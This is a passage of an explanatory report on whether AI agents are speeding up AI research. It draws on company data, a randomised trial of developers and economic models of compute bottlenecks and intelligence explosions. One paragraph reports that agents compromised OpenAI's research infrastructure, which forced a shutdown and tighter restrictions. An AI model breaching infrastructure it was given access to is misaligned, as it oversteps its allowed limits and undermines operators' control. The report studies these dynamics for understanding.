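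The agents' work is concentrated in a few parts of the research process. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and monitoring of training runs also increased, but high-level planning remained a very small share. The amount of text is a poor guide to importance, since a decision to cancel a project may take one line. Still, this breakdown fits Anthropic's observation that people mostly decide what to do, while AI carries out a growing share of the work.

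The agents also need human help. From February to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An agent that needs help once in an afternoon can still save a person most of that time, but someone must be available to notice the problem.

Agents have also changed how OpenAI's staff work with each other. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them so that it can work on other improvements. Posts to one of the main internal help channels have also declined. This removes a bottleneck, because researchers no longer have to wait for an expert. But one Anthropic employee regretted that Claude had replaced the small favours colleagues used to do each other, which the employee described as a way of staying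 aware of one another. If people learn what other teams are doing partly by asking for help, a laboratory could lose some of its shared knowledge while each member becomes more productive.

OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. The company notes that they also had many more chips. As is usual in company records, the agents, chips and staff all increased together, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

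On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a system it used for training, then brought it back with tighter restrictions. Further restrictions took effect on August 7 for Astra, its newest model, because of concerns about the model's hacking ability. In the following week, the chips assigned to a type of post-training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but more work on other models made up for about 85% of the reduction. OpenAI clearly had other experiments waiting for chips, since it could fill most of the idle ones within a week. The episode also shows a drawback of using agents for research, because OpenAI had to pause some training on its latest models for two weeks while it made its systems safer. Human researchers rarely cause delays of that kind.

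Google DeepMind's result was very different from Anthropic's. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. AI may still have helped, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory might need AI just to maintain its old pace. The company may also have sped up since it collected the data.

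It is unclear why Anthropic's progress seems to have accelerated while Google DeepMind's does not. Anthropic may have better research agents or use them more, or the two companies may measure progress differently. Google's work may also depend more on very large training runs, which AI can't speed up. Nobody outside the companies has the data to decide between these explanations. A method for applying one index to both companies' unreleased models would help more than another survey of staff. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies also report what share of their research spending goes to capital, such as chips, rather than staff. A rising share could be a sign that AI is replacing human labour, but the share would also rise if chips became more expensive.

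### Who benefits from which answer

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out, and investors may pay more for a company whose progress is accelerating. Critics also see a commercial motive in Anthropic's warnings. To Vima reports that David Sacks, an investor and informal adviser to President Trump, has accused the company's leaders of seeking regulation that would protect them from competitors, and that others regard talk of dangerous models as marketing.

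But Anthropic also has reasons to report a smaller speed-up. Its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has probably crossed it. If Anthropic admits to crossing it, the company may have to take more precautions. This could help explain why the August report was cautious, although honest uncertainty would explain it too. However, evidence of rapid acceleration also makes a stronger case for the industry to slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September.

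OpenAI relied on its own measurements when it declared that it had met its target of an automated research intern. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company published those results at about the same time as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. Google's finding of no speed-up may reassure regulators but is less likely to excite investors.

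METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its work. It does accept free access to models from the companies it evaluates, and it couldn't do a study like this one without their permission, so it might be reluctant to offend them. But METR also exists to warn about dangerous AI capabilities, which gives it some reason to find them. Any particular number could still be right despite these interests, but they are a good reason to prefer measurements made before anyone knew which answer would be convenient.

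### A controlled trial with programmers

Researchers outside the AI companies have better opportunities to run controlled studies, although mostly on ordinary software. The best-known is a randomised trial that Joel Becker and colleagues at METR published in July 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces their summary. They recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

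Before they started, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. A task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, though the developers believed it took about 80. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their gain by the same factor in March 2026, their true gain was about 2.7 times instead of 4. Their error may have been different, but the trial shows that even skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

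The slowdown finding is out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were far less capable than the models of late 2026, and they already knew their projects extremely well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data on how AI speeds developers up. Such trials are also becoming harder to run, because developers who depend on AI may refuse tasks they would have to do without it. A trial that loses those developers or tasks will underestimate the benefit.

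### What researchers expect

Interviews can show what researchers think is holding them back, though they can't measure speed. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers, mainly about how the tasks in AI research differ and when AI might be able to do them. Leibowich and colleagues asked five researchers to imagine that AI had taken over all of AI research, then asked about bottlenecks and where the extra labour would speed up progress. Both samples are too small to show how common an opinion is.

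The largest of the three is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), who interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five came from other companies and nonprofits.

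Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which AI would first make programmers faster, then handle parts of a research project while people set the direction, and finally complete whole projects by itself. They expected the need for human oversight to slow research at first. One professor thought that once AI could do everything else, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people from the process.

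Compute came up in ten interviews, mostly as a reason for companies to keep their best research systems to themselves, because chips can't be used for customers and research at the same time. One former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, in which case a company could gain more by using a system than by selling access to it. Ten people also mentioned pressure to sell access, because companies need revenue and investors. Of the 25 people interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable coding and research systems for their own use. This has partly happened at Anthropic, where the models behind the acceleration that METR reported include some that the company had not released.

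Some of the other expectations have already been exceeded. One company researcher imagined a future tool like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that would make coding five times as fast. Less than a year later, Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024. But Anthropic as a whole had probably not doubled its speed, so people can be right about a tool and still overestimate what it will do for research.

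The researchers disagreed most about what would happen after AI could do research by itself. Those at frontier companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. They also disagreed about how soon it might happen and what governments should do. Even so, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

That last figure probably overstates concern in the field as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% agreed to take part. They found seven participants through publications on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. People who don't take the subject seriously are less likely to write about it or spend an hour discussing it.

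The split between companies and universities is harder to interpret. Company researchers can see unreleased models and the results of large experiments, so they may know more. But they work among people who have staked their careers on rapid progress, and many own shares that would gain value if it continued. Academics have less to gain from optimism, but few have worked with thousands of chips or a large team of agents.

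## Economic models: how far more researchers can make up for limited compute

AI companies usually add agents, chips and staff at the same time, so we can't tell from their records what would happen if only the number of researchers grew. Economists study that question with a production function, a formula for how much a given combination of inputs produces. People who think chips hold back AI research and people who expect millions of AI researchers to transform it can use the same formula. Much of their disagreement is about one number in it, which measures how easily researchers can substitute for chips.

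### Researchers, compute and the elasticity of substitution

Let L be the amount of research labour, whether human or AI, and K the compute available for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine them with a standard formula from economics:

F = [aKᵖ + (1 − a)Lᵖ]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort and a is the weight on compute. The number in dispute is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to do the same amount of research as cheaply as possible will use σ% more compute per researcher. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, because more of one is then of limited use without more of the other.

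As an example, give both inputs a weight of 0.5 and let both start at 1, so that F is also 1. Then multiply L by 1,000 and leave K alone. The formula becomes simple at three values of σ:

- At 0.5, F = 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L) = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.0005), so effort roughly doubles.
- At 1, F = √(K × L) = √1,000, so effort rises about 32-fold.
- At 2, F = (0.5√K + 0.5√L)² = (0.5 + 15.8)², so effort rises about 266-fold.

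The table gives research effort for other amounts of labour, with compute still fixed at 1.

| Elasticity (σ) | A tenth of the labour | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 |

The elasticity matters much more for a million copies than for ten. With equal weights on labour and compute, an elasticity of 0.5 makes the formula equivalent to Amdahl's law when compute accounts for half of the job, so no amount of labour can more than double the total. Every elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but with the same weights it rises to 16-fold at 0.8 and 512-fold at 0.9. Adding researchers can therefore produce very large gains even if researchers and compute are complements.

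METR's rough estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled is compatible with all three rows, because nobody knows how many human researchers Anthropic's agents are equivalent to. If progress keeps pace with effort, doubling progress takes 3.3 times the labour at an elasticity of 2, 4 times at 1, and an almost unlimited amount at 0.5.

Chan and colleagues argue that AI could bring large gains because losing most human researchers would slow progress dramatically. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* makes a similar argument with an imaginary laboratory that has as much compute as today's laboratories but far fewer researchers and less time. The table shows that only when the elasticity is 1 does losing nine-tenths of researchers divide research effort by the same factor that having ten times as many would multiply it by. At an elasticity of 0.5, the loss would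 cut research effort by 82%, but the tenfold increase would add only 82%. At 2, the loss would cut it by 57% and the increase would add 333%. So if laboratories really could not manage without most of their researchers, that would slightly favor a low elasticity, at which extra researchers help least.

The equal weights are an assumption, but Cunningham and colleagues explain how to estimate the real ones from spending. If a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the company adds 1% more of that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With a weight of one-third on labour and an elasticity of 1, a thousand times as much labour would raise effort 10-fold instead of 32-fold.

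AI researchers also run on chips, so a company has to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments. OpenAI has been moving towards more AI labour. According to a July 2026 statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote, the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share presumably started out tiny, but OpenAI would hardly have made this choice if extra labour were worthless without extra experiments.

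### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they compared compute per employee with the ratio of pay to the price of compute. If companies use much more compute per employee as compute becomes cheaper relative to pay, the elasticity is high.

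This method gave an elasticity of 2.58. At that elasticity, a thousand times as much labour would raise research effort about 330-fold in the example with equal weights.

But the calculation treats a given amount of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the best current models. A researcher in 2016 could test an idea at close to full scale with a few chips, but the same chips would not get near the scale of a 2024 model. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions, so a thousand times as many researchers would add nothing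 without more experiments.

Both results come from the same history. Chips became much cheaper relative to pay, and companies bought much more compute per employee, as they would if compute could substitute for people. Meanwhile, frontier models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. Companies kept running these experiments, as they would if people could not substitute for them.

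The data behind both estimates are weak. The staff numbers include people in sales and operations. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate for the same company and year is that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. The error would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both elasticities could be wrong. The second is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes.

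The higher estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, while the original estimate is above it. In the example, using 0.89 would reduce the gain from 330-fold to about 16-fold.

Better statistics might not settle the question, because the answer depends mostly on how far researchers can trust small experiments. If a result at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the result at full scale, a company can run a thousand experiments with the compute it would need for one full-scale experiment. Whitfill and Wu assume that this advantage is fixed, but compute would be less of a bottleneck if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments.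 Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolation from very small experiments already works and that further research could improve it. The TasteVal results give this some support, since newer models need much less compute to reach a given score, but the test did not check whether their solutions would work at a larger scale.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Past progress offers some evidence on whether small experiments are enough. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of improvement in pre-training between 2012 and 2023. An earlier statistical study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient over that period. The team retrained small models with and without particular innovations. Even after adding estimates from other research, they could account for a gain of less than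 100 times at small scale.

The gap shrinks if some innovations help more as models grow. Two that do are the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM, and a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more text. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training compute typical of notable models in 2023 and reconstructed a total gain of 3,360-fold. The two innovations account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, the natural scale for gains that multiply.

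If that is right, a laboratory of brilliant researchers with only small computers might have tried the Transformer and found it only moderately useful. The result supports Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which experiments have to get larger as frontier models do. It also conflicts with the view of Genewein and colleagues, and of Robin Hanson, that most progress comes from many small improvements. Most of the other changes the team tested improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and together they helped less than their separate effects would suggest.

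The reconstruction depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The team did not test improvements in training data, which may account for many of the small gains, and the study covers only the period before reasoning models. The reconstructed total is also smaller than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason why past gains favoured large models. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would make good use of it. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they might direct their researchers, human or AI, towards methods that get more out of small training runs, as universities already do. If so, past gains depended on scale partly because researchers were looking for methods that did. Nobody has tested this at a frontier company, because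 none has had to stop adding compute.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Even with plenty of compute, each new advance may take more research effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues documented this in 2020. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) summarises their findings that research productivity fell substantially across a range of industries and technologies, and that steady progress required rapidly growing research effort. This happened in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development.

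Economists usually describe it with an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's coauthors, introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, R is research effort and δ is a constant. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the other two terms, λ and β. When λ is below 1, researchers get in each other's way, so twice as many working at once make less than twice as much progress. When β is above 0, the easiest ideas are found first, so each proportional improvement takes more effort than the last.

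The ratio λ/β, called r, measures the returns to research effort. For AI, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for the economy as a whole, which gives an r of about 0.31. These values fit past growth of about 4% a year in research effort and 1.25% a year in productivity.

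In most fields, a low r means that progress continues only if society keeps adding researchers. AI research differs because the AI it produces can do the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The question is whether doubling the workforce is enough to double efficiency again.

The table gives the answer for several values of r, assuming that AI does all the research, researchers don't duplicate each other's work, and experiment compute is never scarce.

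| r | Growth in total past effort needed to double efficiency | Growth in workforce from that doubling | Time to the next doubling, if the last took 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 24 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 10.7 months |
| 1.9 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 8.6 months |

Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before and progress fades. Above 1, each takes less time.

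Chan and colleagues use estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months if r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared.

Estimates of r are very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's range is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models and 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and another study estimated 0.83 for computer chess. More importantly, past researchers had more compute every year. Suppose that experiment compute grew about as fast as staff, that the two inputs have equal weight and that the elasticity of substitution is 1. If compute then stops growing, research effort grows only half as fast as labour, so a measured r of 1.9 is effectively 0.95 and progress no longer accelerates.

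The conditions for runaway progress are even stricter when the elasticity is below 1. Whitfill and Wu show that, with compute fixed, ideas would then have to become so much easier to find as technology improves that a constant number of human researchers could also set off runaway progress. They consider this fairly implausible. Little can therefore be inferred about runaway progress from an estimate of r without an estimate of the elasticity.

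### Why many weak researchers may not equal one strong one

Another weakness of Jones's equation is that it measures research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This matters a great deal for copies of an ordinary AI researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. According to the equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and Ted Chiang similarly doubted that any number of average programmers would make a major breakthrough.

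Tadepalli replaces the single quantity with many research tasks, all of which contribute to progress and none of which can fully replace the others. AI can then improve in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. With fixed chips and staff, acceleration is self-sustaining only if both improve fast enough, and rapid improvement in one cannot make up for slow improvement in the other.

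If AI became far more efficient but no more capable, it would finish its own tasks using almost no resources, and research would be limited by the tasks that only people can do. Suppose AI could do 90% of tasks and people concentrated on the remaining 10%. Research output could then rise at most 10-fold if the tasks could not substitute for each other at all. With the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370-fold. That is a very large one-off gain, but further improvements in efficiency would add almost nothing to it.

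Suppose AI's capability grows while its efficiency stays the same. AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to cover all of them. The number of AI researchers never rises, so progress slows as the problems get harder.

Tadepalli calculated a separate return for each condition to test whether both hold. As with r, a value above 1 means that one doubling of research effort yields more than enough progress to produce the next.

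The main evidence on efficiency is the fall in compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a science benchmark. Tadepalli combined this with three estimates based on training and concluded that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. The return is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead used METR's time horizon, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023. About 46% of that growth came from better software and the rest from more compute. The spread of task lengths in METR's collection implies that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives a return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

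The figure for capability is probably too optimistic. It assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, and that METR's tasks have the same spread of lengths as real research. But METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and AI has done badly at short pieces of research that need judgement, such as designing an evaluation. If people still choose what to work on while AI takes over ever longer programming tasks, the human share will shrink more slowly than the calculation implies.

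Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range of each input. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough (returns above 1) in 49% of them, only capability did in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% is how often the conditions hold in this model when the inputs vary as widely as published estimates do, not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

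The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The sources Tadepalli combined also imply very different returns. The running-cost data alone would give about 1.4, while the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale would give about 0.1. However, Gundlach and colleagues studied the cost of training models, which is less relevant here than the cost of running them.

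This model counts only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out the compute used for experiments, which Tadepalli describes as potentially one of the biggest bottlenecks. If the supply of chips stays fixed, adding experiments could only make the conditions harder to meet. On the other hand, the model can represent AI with much better research taste than any person only as more efficient work on tasks that people can already do.

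A model by Tom Davidson and three colleagues also includes tasks that are hard to automate. Chan and colleagues report that, in this model, progress could in principle accelerate explosively even if some tasks always remain for people, provided that automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware. This weakens the common objection that a single task left to humans must eventually stop the acceleration, because that task may never become a fixed limit if it keeps shrinking as a share of the whole. But nobody has data on which research tasks will be automated last, or on how much they would slow the rest.

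### Dividing the work

In all the models so far, enough extra research effort can speed up progress by any amount. The parameter λ reduces the benefit of each extra researcher but never brings it to zero. With a λ of 0.75, a thousandfold increase in research effort makes progress 178 times as fast, and a millionfold increase makes it about 32,000 times as fast.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right. For example, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and some of those steps must wait for others.

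AI research is also hard to speed up by doing more work in parallel. Some calculations in training need the results of earlier ones, so more chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't make each experiment shorter. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, since making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing, and they have to learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

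Trammell therefore adds another input, parallelisation technology, which covers whatever lets many researchers work usefully at once. A simulator that lets engineers test changes to a factory in parallel is one example, and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is another. Useful research effort is limited either by the number of researchers or by this technology, whichever is scarcer. What happens after automation then depends on how fast the technology improves:

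- If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the earlier models are still correct.
- If it improves faster than AI technology in general but more slowly than the number of researchers, progress still explodes, only later.
- If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress permanently, but the rate does not keep rising.

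An r above 1 is therefore still necessary for an explosion on fixed chips and staff, but no longer sufficient. Trammell expects a large jump in coordination when AI takes over from people, because copies start with the same knowledge and can instantly share code and records of experiments. The copies' similarity is currently a severe limitation. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. But developers may eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than human ones.

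*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a milder version of the same limit. A growing population of AI researchers would first share out the tasks that are easy to divide. The remaining work would be harder and harder to divide, so the first thousand copies could be very useful even if the next million were not.

No one has measured how quickly parallelisation technology improves. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for the same length of time, and recording the group size at which additional agents stop helping. Researchers could then improve the agents' coordination tools and measure how much that group size changes.

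### Where institutions enter the models

Trammell's new input is the closest these models come to including institutions. Dividing up work and sharing results well depends partly on software and partly on how a laboratory is run. The parameter λ also reflects institutions to some extent, since badly organised researchers duplicate more work. But λ is constant in these models, so a laboratory cannot raise it by reorganising.

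Elsewhere, economists mostly assume that institutions work perfectly. The laboratory in Tadepalli's model always assigns people and chips to tasks in the way that produces the most research. Whitfill and Wu have to assume that companies choose the cheapest mixture of compute and staff, because otherwise they couldn't estimate the elasticity from the companies' choices. They also adjust for permanent differences in productivity between companies, which removes any lasting advantage from better management. This is sensible for estimating an elasticity, but it means that their result doesn't measure how much good management helps.

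The equations also have no terms for checking results, for trust, or for who is allowed to decide what goes into a training run. Without a term for checking, a million agents that each report a lucky success would count as a million productive researchers. An institutional critic could reasonably object that the models leave out exactly what is in dispute. But the omission could favour either side, because AI could overwhelm a laboratory's ability to check results, and it could also take over managers' work and make the laboratory better organised.

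### A one-off speed-up or a lasting acceleration

In these models, the elasticity of substitution, λ and the limits on parallel work determine how much faster research becomes when a laboratory gains a large AI workforce. The returns to research effort help determine whether the improvement then becomes self-reinforcing. Even with an r of 0.5, a company that added a thousand good researchers for every one it had would make faster progress for a while. The speed-up would fade as ideas became harder to find, unless the company kept adding researchers or chips.

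Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a 15% rise in research productivity per point on a capabilities index. They estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which implies returns to research effort of about 1. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. With no extra people or chips, the next tripling will take longer unless those 7 points triple research effort, which requires a productivity gain of about 15% per point.

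Their 9% estimate of the actual gain comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in their own output after a 16-point rise in the index. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold increase would imply a gain of only about 4%.

But the threshold is just as uncertain. One of the estimates they list has software efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. The same formula then gives a threshold of about 7%, which the 9% gain would exceed. So the finding that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining depends heavily on which estimate of past progress is right.

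A measured acceleration might also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and give the example of a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half of the computation, AI could make its part a thousand times as efficient, but the whole process would become only about twice as efficient. Progress would seem to take off while AI was making those improvements. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

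Compute is also unlikely to stay fixed for long. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, and the world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, research effort is proportional to compute once researchers are abundant. A company in that position would get the one-off doubling from AI labour, and after that its research effort would grow only as fast as its supply of chips.

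Ord argues that AI progress cannot become infinite by a definite date if each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time. Economists' equations predict that it can when feedback is strong enough, because they treat improvement as continuous. In reality, an AI system has to find a better method, and a new system has to be trained with it, before the next round can start. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it has a minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period, so progress stays finite however large each improvement is.

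In Ray Solomonoff's argument for runaway progress, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. If no doubling can take less than three months, the acceleration stops at the fourth. Speed would still double every three months after that, eight times as often as at the start.

Ord finds it quite plausible that growth will be steady while humans do the research, then speed up as AI takes over more of the work and shortens each round of improvement. On this path, growth later settles at a much faster steady rate, then levels off as the technology approaches some limit. While growth is speeding up, an observer could not tell from the growth figures whether the acceleration would continue. Ord recommends that companies report how long their current rounds of improvement take, particularly for pre-training and for post-training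 on tasks with checkable answers.
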